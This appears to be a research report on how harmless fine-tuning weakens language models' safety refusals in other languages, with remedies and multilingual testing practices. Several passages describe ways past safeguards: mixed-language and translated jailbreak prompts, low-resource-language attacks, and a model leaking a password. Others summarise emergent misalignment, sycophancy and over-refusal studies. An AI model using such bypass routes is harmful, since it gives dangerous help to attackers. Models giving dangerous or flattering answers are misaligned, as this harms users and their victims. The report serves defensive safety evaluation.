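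Tiny Aya fits the idea of an equal shift with unequal results fairly well. Nikkumbh and colleagues measured how far their harmless fine-tuning moved requests along the model's original refusal direction. English and Korean requests both moved about 3.5 units, with a difference of only 0.08. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 71.1% of the dangerous requests in English but only 59.8% in Korean. The refusal rate then fell by 5.3 percentage points in English and 10.3 in Korean.

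However, estimated refusals rose slightly in Arabic and Bengali. Nikkumbh and colleagues also added the refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model. On 80 requests, this cut the Korean flagged rate from 21.2% to 1.2%, but the model then refused a quarter of harmless questions. Such a blunt intervention would suppress dangerous answers whatever their cause, so the result does not show that the drift was responsible. The researchers conclude that none of these measurements establishes a mechanism.

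### Could it just be damage?

Fine-tuning might instead make the model worse at everything, including safety. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this by altering their finished adapter. They scaled its correction down, and separately replaced it with random corrections of the same size. These are the changes from the original model, for one seed:

| Correction applied | Korean flagged rate, in points | English flagged rate, in points | General quality score, from 1 to 7 |
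|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the fine-tuning | +3.8 | −1.4 | −0.08 |
| Half | +5.5 | −1.4 | −0.24 |
| Three quarters | +9.3 | +1.0 | −0.32 |
| All of it | +14.1 | 0.0 | −0.38 |
| Random, first draw | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.02 |
| Random, second draw | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.04 |

The random corrections show that the size of the change alone does not explain the Korean rise. But they do not rule out damage, because they did not lower the quality score either.

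The quarter-strength correction is weak evidence that safety can be lost without damage. Across three seeds, it raised the Korean rate by 4.0 points with no detected fall in quality. But subtracting the guard's increased flagging of harmless questions leaves a rise of 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.9, which includes zero. Also, at a quarter of the strength, the Korean rise is 27% of its full size and the loss of quality is 21%, which is roughly what we would expect if damage caused both.

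The effect of training length gives some further support to the damage explanation. The team tried five settings, with one seed each. Halving the number of passes through the data produced the largest Korean rise (21.0 points) and the lowest quality score, while doubling it produced the smallest rise (11.3 points) and the highest score.

The experiment with news summaries suggests that the content of the training examples matters, as well as the damage to the model's general quality. The training improved the model at its intended job but lowered its general quality score by 0.45, about as much as in the main experiment (0.43). If damage were the whole cause, the Korean flagged rate should have risen by a similar amount in both experiments, but it rose by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.7 in the main experiment.

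### A small internal shift can have a large effect

Hawkins and colleagues found that more drift did not reliably weaken refusals further. They calculated a direction much like Arditi's from 44 dangerous and 44 harmless English requests, then measured how far fine-tuning in each of nine languages moved it. In four of the six models, larger shifts went with behaviour closer to the original. The smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance in both Llama models, and with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The other two models showed no consistent pattern. Training in English moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance least.

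Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a slight shift leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that some models then answer while others refuse. This interpretation rests on correlations across only nine training languages. Alternatively, distance may be the wrong measure, because a large shift perpendicular to the refusal component can leave it unchanged, while a small shift directly against it weakens it. In either case, a developer cannot use the size of a model's internal change to judge whether it is safe after fine-tuning.

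### Improvements can travel too

The same sharing lets developers improve a model in languages for which they have no training data. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training on English preferences for non-toxic text reduced toxicity in 17 languages. For one model, mGPT, the probability of a toxic output fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent.

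Fine-tuning a model in one language can seriously reduce its fluency in others. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) tested seven models in 20 languages. Training in English against stereotypes and toxic language also reduced both in other languages, though less in those with little text in the model's original training data. Wherever this happened, the models also became worse at writing in those languages, and some stopped answering in the user's language. For example, after English training against toxicity, Llama 3.1's answer to one German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was also no longer in German.

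### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also have effects far beyond its topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect in Qwen2.5-14B to a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

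Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in the same Qwen model but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Good examples seemed to cure the model almost immediately and permanently, but the team could misalign it again once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the effect in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. In their tests, it spread more to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic, and good examples from almost any task or topic reversed it.

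Emergent misalignment is at most an analogy for the retailer's problem. It comes from fine-tuning on bad examples, and the retailer's examples are harmless. It also appears mainly as harmful answers to harmless questions, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test made up of dangerous questions.

### Training the refusals back in

The simplest remedy is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) showed that a small set of safety examples can make a model much safer, and that too many make it overcautious. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals that Tiny Aya had given in English, Korean and Chinese, and mixed them into the training data, using either one or five copies of each.

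They compared this with SafeGrad, a method that Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, developed for training data that may contain harmful examples. At each training step, SafeGrad calculates two gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how a step changes the weights. One, g_task, comes from the customer's examples. The other, g_safe, comes from a small set of dangerous requests on which the model should keep answering as the original did. If the two conflict, meaning that g_task·g_safe is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

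g′ = g_task − (g_task·g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

It then adds g_safe to the result, so that each step also trains the model on safety. The technique is known as gradient surgery.

The next table averages results from the two seeds that Nikkumbh and colleagues used to compare the remedies. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refuses. Because the test uses only such questions, ordinary customers would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

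| Version of Tiny Aya | Korean flagged rate | English over-refusal | Korean over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% |

Five copies brought the Korean rate almost back to where it started, but the model then refused about 50% more harmless English questions than the original had. SafeGrad reversed less of the rise in the Korean rate but kept refusals of harmless questions close to their original level. It also lengthened training by about 14%, which hardly matters for such a short run.

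Nobody has read the repaired models' answers. The guard may respond to explicit refusal phrases, which mixing teaches the model to use, so part of mixing's measured advantage may not be real. The refusals used for mixing also came from the same benchmark as the test, though from different requests. On the second list of dangerous requests, the Korean rate was still 7.2 points lower with SafeGrad than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 8.5 points lower with five copies.

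The side effects of these fixes vary between models and tasks. On Granite, SafeGrad lowered the Korean flagged rate from 40.3% to 15.1%, below the original model's 19.2%, but English over-refusal rose to about 24%, from 9.6% in the original. In the news-summary experiment, mixing in five copies of the refusals lowered the Korean flagged rate by 5.6 points without making the summaries worse, while SafeGrad had no detected effect on that rate. English over-refusal rose above the original level by 9.5 points with mixing and 4.8 points with SafeGrad.

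Yi and colleagues had found SafeGrad far better than mixing, but on different data, in which 5% to 25% of the training examples were harmful. Unsafe answers averaged 4.0% with SafeGrad and 22.8% with mixing, though the two methods did about equally well when only 5% of the examples were harmful. On purely harmless data, the two gradients hardly conflicted: their cosine was 0.02, where −1 would mean complete opposition. SafeGrad would then have little to remove, and probably helps mainly because it keeps training the model on refusals, much as mixing does. A retailer that knows its data is harmless may therefore gain little from the more complicated method, while a cloud service that accepts training data from strangers has more reason to use it.

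Neither remedy necessarily needs examples in every language. Tiny Aya refused fewer dangerous Swahili requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but SafeGrad raised its refusal rate to 4.6 points above the original level without using any Swahili examples. This is encouraging for languages a developer has overlooked, but the figures depend on a guard that performed poorly in Swahili.

Other methods target refusal more directly. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes holding a model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related words during fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes putting the original refusal direction back into the model's weights after fine-tuning. In a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data, this lowered the score of one automated attack from 31 to 4. If refusal directions are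 as widely shared as Wang and colleagues found, both methods could protect other languages too.

### Keeping languages apart

The retailer could also use software to detect the language of each message and send Korean ones to the original model, without the adapter. Korean customers would then get an assistant that has not learned the shop's returns policy or style.

Training a separate Korean adapter would fix that, but it would not make the answers safe. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiments, 600 harmless Korean rows alone raised the Korean flagged rate by 11.2 points, about as much as 600 Chinese rows did. Separate adapters prevent spillover between languages, but each can still weaken safety in its own language, so each needs its own test. Language detection is the weak point because customers mix languages in one message or write Korean in Latin letters.

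A stricter option is to block every language that nobody has tested. A shop that has tested only English and Chinese would turn away speakers of 68 of Tiny Aya's 70 languages. A working block would prevent every unsafe answer in those languages, but also every useful one. Suppose one in a thousand Korean messages is a dangerous request. Human readers found that Tiny Aya gave six to ten more unsafe answers per hundred dangerous requests after fine-tuning. Out of 10,000 Korean messages, ten would be dangerous, and fine-tuning would add at most about one unsafe answer. Blocking Korean would prevent that answer but also turn away 9,990 harmless messages.

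That may be worth it for an assistant that could give someone detailed help with a weapon. For a shop's help desk, it seems worth it only as a stopgap until someone has tested the language.

### Retesting

A developer has to retest the model to know whether it needs a repair or whether a repair has worked, though retesting does not itself fix anything. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend repeating the safety test in every language the model will serve, including those absent from the training data. They would also run the guard on answers to harmless questions, to see how much of a change comes from the guard reacting to style, and have a native speaker read a sample without knowing which model wrote which answer.

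None of this takes much computing. One round of their tests in four languages took 2,463 requests, and all the cloud computing they rented for the project cost $39.60 at list price. Human reading takes longer, but one of the Korean readers marked 640 answers in under two hours. Finding such readers for every language is probably harder than paying for their time.

Even a careful retest can miss local dangers if both the questions and the guard, a model that flags harmful text, come from elsewhere. In *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half of them harmful, including imitations of security notices from the shopping site Shopee. They compared IBM's general-purpose guard with one they had trained on Taiwanese examples. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines missed harms and false alarms, the local guard scored 0.66 higher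 on scams and 0.43 higher on illegal financial advice, though it did slightly worse on English tests. These guards judged users' messages, not a model's answers, but a retailer faces a similar problem. If it tests its assistant only with translated questions about bombs and drugs, it will not find out whether the assistant now helps people write fake delivery notices in Korean.

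## How much safety testing is done in languages other than English?

Most published safety testing is in English, and many of the tests in other languages are translations of English ones. The most quoted figure comes from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) contain only English. Ten contain only Chinese, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish have one each. The other sixteen combine English with at least one more language.

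This count includes only datasets that anyone can download, so it leaves out companies' private tests. It includes datasets on social bias and moral values as well as dangerous requests. One of the sixteen mixed datasets uses machine translation to cover 106 languages, while the other 143 datasets together cover only 31.

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted safety research papers by language. They collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research as English. Half of the English-only papers never name the language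 they study. The researchers chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so the imbalance in the whole field may be larger.

Safety testing is also uneven among languages other than English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies that tested other languages. The datasets cover 111 languages in total, but Chinese appears in 22 datasets and French in 19, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. Because the review selected studies that went beyond English, it cannot be used to estimate how much of the field's work is in English. To judge the models' answers, 26 of 42 studies relied entirely on automatic methods, and only four relied entirely on people.

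All three counts stop by mid-2025, and several large non-English tests have appeared since.

### A joint test in ten languages

The broadest official attempt to compare AI safety across languages is a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. The organisers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). They had these translated into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts through two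 open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model judged the answers, and then people who knew each language judged them again.

The human raters found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model was which. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of them acceptably. The Japanese team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

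On privacy, the best-scoring language beat English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. French did better than English on private information but worse on jailbreaking, so their overall scores differed by only about one point.

Human raters and the automatic judge disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), compared with 6.7% in Korean. Many of the disagreements matter little for safety. The Japanese team's count covers 800 answers, 400 from each model, to prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property. In 159 cases, the raters and the judge both marked the answer acceptable and differed only on whether it was a refusal. But the raters marked 111 answers unacceptable, and the judge passed 59 of them, so a developer who relied on the judge would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese. The judge never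 rejected an answer that the raters found acceptable.

Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. It also missed simpler failures. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that the password was not "Delta012". The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret.

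In this exercise, most languages had only one test run and few raters. The Japanese raters could also see the automatic verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) warned against using the results to decide whether either model was safe to release. Both models are now old, so the findings about judges will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

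### Models that seem safe because they cannot follow

African languages had hardly any safety tests until 2026, when several research teams published new ones. The largest, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Each local scenario, such as an ethnic dispute in a particular country, has two harmful requests and two harmless ones. A language model wrote the English versions, Google's software translated them, and native speakers labelled and corrected them.

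Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the answers of ten models. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
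| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in safety scores between African languages and English is only about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna, but 31 for Tiny Aya Global, the model in the Korean experiments, and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. Luna was judged by a model from the same OpenAI family, which may have biased the scores in its favour, but that would not explain the wide gaps for the small open models. A shop or a ministry can also fine-tune these small models most easily. The safety score rates how well a model handles both harmful and harmless prompts, so a score of 49 does not mean that 51% of the answers were dangerous.

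Azime and colleagues found that models' answers to dangerous requests were often useless rather than harmful, because they were garbled, incomplete or off the subject. If a test counts everything except harmful help as safe, these failures would raise the model's safety score.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa. An automatic judge counted Qwen2.5-7B as refusing all 500 harmful prompts, but rated 96.2% of those refusals as poor Hausa. The model was also little help with harmless questions. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it often had not engaged with the prompt.

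Such protection lasts only as long as the model is bad at the language. Fine-tuning that improves a model's Hausa could remove that protection, even if it doesn't change the model's tendency to refuse. A tester who recorded only the refusal rate before fine-tuning would think the training had broken a safeguard, when there had never been one.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers rated a sample of 2,160 answers for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the prompt. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of the English prompts and 41% of the Yoruba ones, while its refusals fell from 47% to 1%. Llama 3.1 8B also stopped refusing in Yoruba, but its harmful answers fell from 34% to 11% because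 it understood only 8% of the prompts. Understanding a language does not necessarily make a model more dangerous in it. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, yet its harmful answers fell from 13% in English to 6% in Yoruba.

The comprehension ratings are rough. Raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts but only half of the English ones, presumably because a short refusal gives little sign of whether the model understood. All six models are also old. Together with the AfriGuard scores, though, the results suggest that the gap is now small in at least one recent commercial model but remains wide in small open ones.

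### Why a translated English test falls short

The cheapest way to test a model in Korean is to translate an English test. A translated test will catch a model that readily explains in Korean how to make a bomb, but this method has four weaknesses.

English tests leave out local dangers, such as the fake Shopee notices in the Taiwanese benchmark. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in which a model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 prompts from scratch to cover dangers specific to Nigeria. In Nigerian Pidgin, requests for ethnic and other cultural stereotypes drew harmful answers 44% of the time across all six models, the highest rate of any category. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers seven African languages, reports more harmful answers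 to culturally grounded prompts than to direct translations.

Sometimes the local context makes a prompt harmless. In the joint exercise, a Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A model that complied would have lost marks for helping with something legal there.

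Translation can also change how harmful a request is. The editors of the Hausa training data had to restore harmful intent that the translation software had softened. The Canadian team found that software often produced Mandarin when asked for Cantonese. If the translated request is milder or makes less sense than the original, a model may look safer in that language than it is.

Users also mix languages. Nigerians, for example, commonly switch between English and Yoruba or Pidgin in one message. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but a test that uses only one language per prompt would miss the same weakness in a newer model.

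The last weakness is in how the tests are marked. Azime and colleagues asked several guards to sort the African prompts into safe and unsafe. Nearly half scored about 53 out of 100 or less, where guessing would score about 50. Some, such as Llama Guard, mostly missed harmful prompts, while others flagged harmless ones. General-purpose commercial models did much better. Guards can also become less accurate on a model's answers after fine-tuning, so a weak guard in a neglected language may give wrong results for both how safe the model was originally and how much fine-tuning changed it.

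### What developers report and what they have promised

Companies also test their models privately, and some describe the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In a May 2025 paper, Yong and colleagues examined the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of the 24 models with system cards, 20 supported many languages, but only five had cards that reported safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

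In a developer's document, "multilingual" can refer to a model's capabilities or its training data. Anthropic lists multilingual work among the capabilities on which it tested Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage". Neither statement covers whether the model refuses dangerous requests in, for example, Latvian. To assess that, a deployer needs refusal figures for each language.

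Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, show how much a model's rate of harmful answers can differ between languages. They sent 1,400 dangerous requests in each of twelve European languages to Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. According to their automatic judges, it gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in English, 2.3% in Polish, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version had much lower rates in Slovenian (7.4%) and Latvian (5.6%). A customer who chose the smaller model based on its English score would not have known about its high rates in Slovenian and Latvian.

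On 7 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on multilingual testing for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends separate results for each language and type of harm instead of one overall score. It advises developers to check automatic judges in every language before relying on them, and to have native speakers with expertise in the subject write and grade the tests. It also advises testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure may lie in the model or in the filters around it.

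The brief is advice, and it does not name the languages a developer must cover, set a minimum number or give a deadline. It deals with extreme risks rather than smaller harms, such as a shop's AI assistant helping someone write a fake delivery notice. According to the Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for better multilingual capabilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Recognising that need does not commit a developer to test a particular model in Hausa before release, or to publish the result. Any enforceable duty to test has to come from law or contract.

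### What English testing can find

There is a reasonable case for testing mainly in English. If a model uses much of the same mechanism to refuse requests in different languages, a fault in that mechanism should often show up in English too. English also has the best tests, the most accurate judges and the most people to check them. The joint exercise partly supports this case, since no language fell more than about 15 points behind.

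Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani's main experiment offers stronger support. They took versions of the two Llama models that someone had altered to stop refusing, then trained them to refuse again. With 2,889 English examples alone, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers across all twelve languages fell from 59.4% to 2.5%. Training in all twelve languages, with twelve times as many examples, did no better, at 3.5%. In that model, refusal training in English carried over to the other languages.

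The larger model is the counterexample. After the same English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 0.05% of the English requests, but to 13.5% of the Slovak ones and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. Training in all twelve languages reduced the Slovak and Slovenian rates to 0.7% and 1.5%. With English testing alone, the larger model would have looked almost perfect, and the two cases would have been indistinguishable. Nikkumbh and colleagues found the same pattern in Korean.

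So English tests are a good way to find faults, but a poor way to establish that other languages have none.

The other argument for testing in English is cost. There are more than 7,000 languages, and nobody can test them all thoroughly. The Forum estimates that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20. But fine-tuners don't need to test every language, because a model like Tiny Aya officially supports 70, and most products have users in far fewer.

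The joint exercise's 699 prompts would produce about 49,000 answers in 70 languages. At the Korean reader's pace of about 320 an hour, reading them all would take only about 150 hours. Adapting the prompts to each place would be harder, as would finding readers for the tests on weapons or hacking, who need to know both the language and the subject. A model maker could do this for each major release, but a small retailer could not do it for every fine-tune and would have to choose what to test.

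### Which languages to choose

For ordinary use, a retailer should start by testing the languages its customers write in, which for our shop are English, Chinese and Korean. If only 2% of customers speak Korean, that is a reason to expect fewer incidents in Korean, but not evidence that the model is safe in Korean.

Testing for deliberate misuse should cover more languages than other safety testing. Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards, then translate the answer back. A weakness in Zulu therefore endangers everyone, even if few Zulu speakers use the product. The Forum similarly recommends broader language coverage for jailbreaking tests than for others. For the other tests, it suggests three tiers: full testing in a set of priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum safety standard for languages with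 little available text.

Choosing priority languages by number of speakers alone would select languages that already have plenty of text, such as Spanish and Mandarin. A better sample would also vary the script, the language family, the amount of text available and how often the model refused before fine-tuning. Results in one language only partly predict results in a related one. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found similar results for some close pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese. But after English-only training, their larger model gave harmful answers to 13.5% of requests in Slovak and 3.2% in Czech, although speakers of the two languages can largely understand each other.

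Picking some of the test languages at random for each release would help prevent a developer from preparing only for a known list. A random sample is better at finding widespread faults than faults that affect only a few languages. Suppose a developer tests ten of Tiny Aya's 70 languages, picked at random, and each test would reveal any fault in that language. A fault that affects half of the languages is almost certain to turn up, while one that affects seven has a 68% chance.

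Testers also have to choose between covering more languages and using more prompts in each. Large changes take fewer prompts to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, running about 90 prompts both before and after fine-tuning gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 18%, roughly the flagged rise in Korean. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes more than 1,000 prompts each time. A sensible plan would be to run a short test in every language the model handles, then a longer one wherever the short test shows a rise or the product has many users. In 70 short tests, one or two would show a rise by chance alone, so a rise in a short test is only a reason to test further.

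The short test would have to rely on automatic judges, which are weakest in the least-studied languages. It should at least count answers that miss the point separately from refusals, as *TukaBench* does, so that a model does not pass by failing to understand. For languages where no judge has been checked against human readers, the result should be recorded as "unknown".

Developers should then publish the figure for every language and highlight the worst one. Yong and colleagues show why with older results for ten languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3 for harmlessness, but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). A buyer with customers in Bangladesh would choose differently depending on which figure the developers published.

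## Who is hurt, and would anyone notice?

No public case has yet established that fine-tuning a model for one language harmed a speaker of another. Hawkins et al. and Nikkumbh et al. measured spillover with test prompts, and neither study reports an injured user. We can still use the models' behavior in those tests to work out who would be hurt. Other companies' neglect of users' languages gives some idea of how likely it is that anyone would notice.

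### Four kinds of harm

Most safety tests check for dangerous advice. Hawkins and colleagues give two examples in English. After training on harmless Chinese text, Llama-3.2-1B began to name a place when asked for the most covert spot in London for a murder. After training on harmless Portuguese text, Gemma-3-1B began to describe what a home-made bomb consists of. Both did so in all three runs, while the versions trained in English never complied. The first victims are the people the user attacks, who may not speak the user's language or have heard of the product. If the question is about self-harm or drug doses, the first victim is the user. If someone dies, paying medical bills and lost earnings does not make up for the death.

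A model can give dangerous advice just by agreeing with the user. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how often six models preferred a reply that endorsed a user's harmful or mistaken view to one that disagreed or refused. The rate was 11 to 36 percentage points higher in five languages with almost no training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in languages with plenty of it. In one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was about as wide for topics such as drugs and illegal activities as for harmless ones.

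Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, had the widest gap, although it had no such gap in the low-resource languages. Adapting a model to one market could produce this pattern, but Shah and colleagues did not compare the model before and after adaptation, so they cannot show that it did. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to two ready-made replies instead of reading what the models wrote.

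Over-refusal first affects people with harmless questions. A customer who asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, and is refused, misses a useful warning. Usually the person loses a few minutes and has to make a phone call, which is too little to claim compensation for. The loss is larger when a chatbot is the main way to reach a public service and a refusal causes someone to miss a deadline, though a payment could make up for most of that.

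A repair made for one group of customers can make the model refuse harmless questions from another. Tiny Aya originally refused 7.6% of harmless Swahili questions. It refused 4% after ordinary fine-tuning, but about 9% when refusals were mixed once into the training data, even though none of those refusals was in Swahili. These figures are rough because they rely on labels from the guard that Nikkumbh and colleagues found unreliable in Swahili.

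Fine-tuning can also make ordinary answers worse, even in the language it was meant for. The Llama models that Hawkins and colleagues trained on Irish became worse at predicting Irish text, but the same kind of test in English showed no damage. Poor training data may be the reason, since reviewers found 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The first person hurt is the one who relies on a wrong answer, such as a customer who loses the price of a coat because a shop's AI assistant gave the wrong deadline for returning it. Because the loss is a sum of money, this is the easiest of the four harms to compensate.

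The last kind is a political or cultural slant meant for another country. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global harms, which people recognise everywhere, from local ones, which depend on a particular culture or history. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a model on Japanese brochures, and its Korean answers start calling the sea between the two countries the Sea of Japan. Most Koreans call it the East Sea, and the name has long been disputed, but a tester from elsewhere would probably see nothing wrong.

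This would hurt Korean readers first, though each only slightly. A political slant could also hurt people who never use the product, such as members of a minority that the answers portray unfairly. Money would be a poor remedy because hardly anyone could put a figure on their loss, so correcting the model would help more.

### Why the people affected rarely find out

A customer sees only the current assistant, while the retailer could ask the model the same Korean question before and after fine-tuning. A saved copy of a dangerous answer would not show that fine-tuning caused it, because the original model gave some dangerous answers too. The guard flagged 5.2% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. If every request that got a flagged answer before would still get one, fine-tuning accounts for about seven in ten of the flagged answers, but nobody can tell from a single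 answer whether it is one of them.

Some of the harms also give nobody a reason to complain. A user who gets help with a scam is satisfied, and the victim sees the scam message but not the conversation that produced it. Someone who gets a refusal may assume the topic is off limits everywhere. A reader may take a slanted answer for a neutral one. The wrong deadline for the coat is the most likely to be noticed, because the customer eventually learns the shop's real policy.

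A customer who notices has a contract with the shop, but usually none with the agency that fine-tuned the model or with the model maker. The complaint has to pass from the shop to the agency and then to the model maker, perhaps in a language that nobody at the agency reads. If the shop uses the assistant as its help desk, a complaint about the assistant may go first to the assistant itself.

Complaints can fail even when there is a form for making them. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 Facebook posts that it judged to be hate speech serious enough to restrict under international law. After a month, 132 had disappeared, and the organisation reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside the country. Facebook removed three, rejected 89 of the reports and never decided the other eight. It removed another 13 posts after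 appeals, leaving 84 up.

Human Rights Myanmar chose the posts itself, and those that survive a month are probably the harder cases. It could not establish why Facebook rejected the reports, so the test does not show that language was the problem. Still, the results show that an individual complaint may achieve little, even about a public post that anyone can look up. A chatbot's answers are usually private, so campaigners cannot collect them in the same way.

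### How an average hides the change

The operator can see far more than any customer, but a single safety figure for the whole product may conceal the problem. The next example is illustrative. The mix of languages is invented, while the rates are those that Nikkumbh and colleagues measured for Tiny Aya. Suppose 97% of the dangerous requests are in English, where fine-tuning raises the flagged rate by 0.9 points, and 3% are in Korean, where it rises by 12.7. The pooled rate then rises by

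0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 12.7 = 0.87 + 0.38 ≈ 1.25 points

The overall figure rises from about 6.85% to 8.10%, which an operator could easily dismiss as noise. Most of the rise comes from English, where it may well be noise, and the Korean change adds only 0.38 points.

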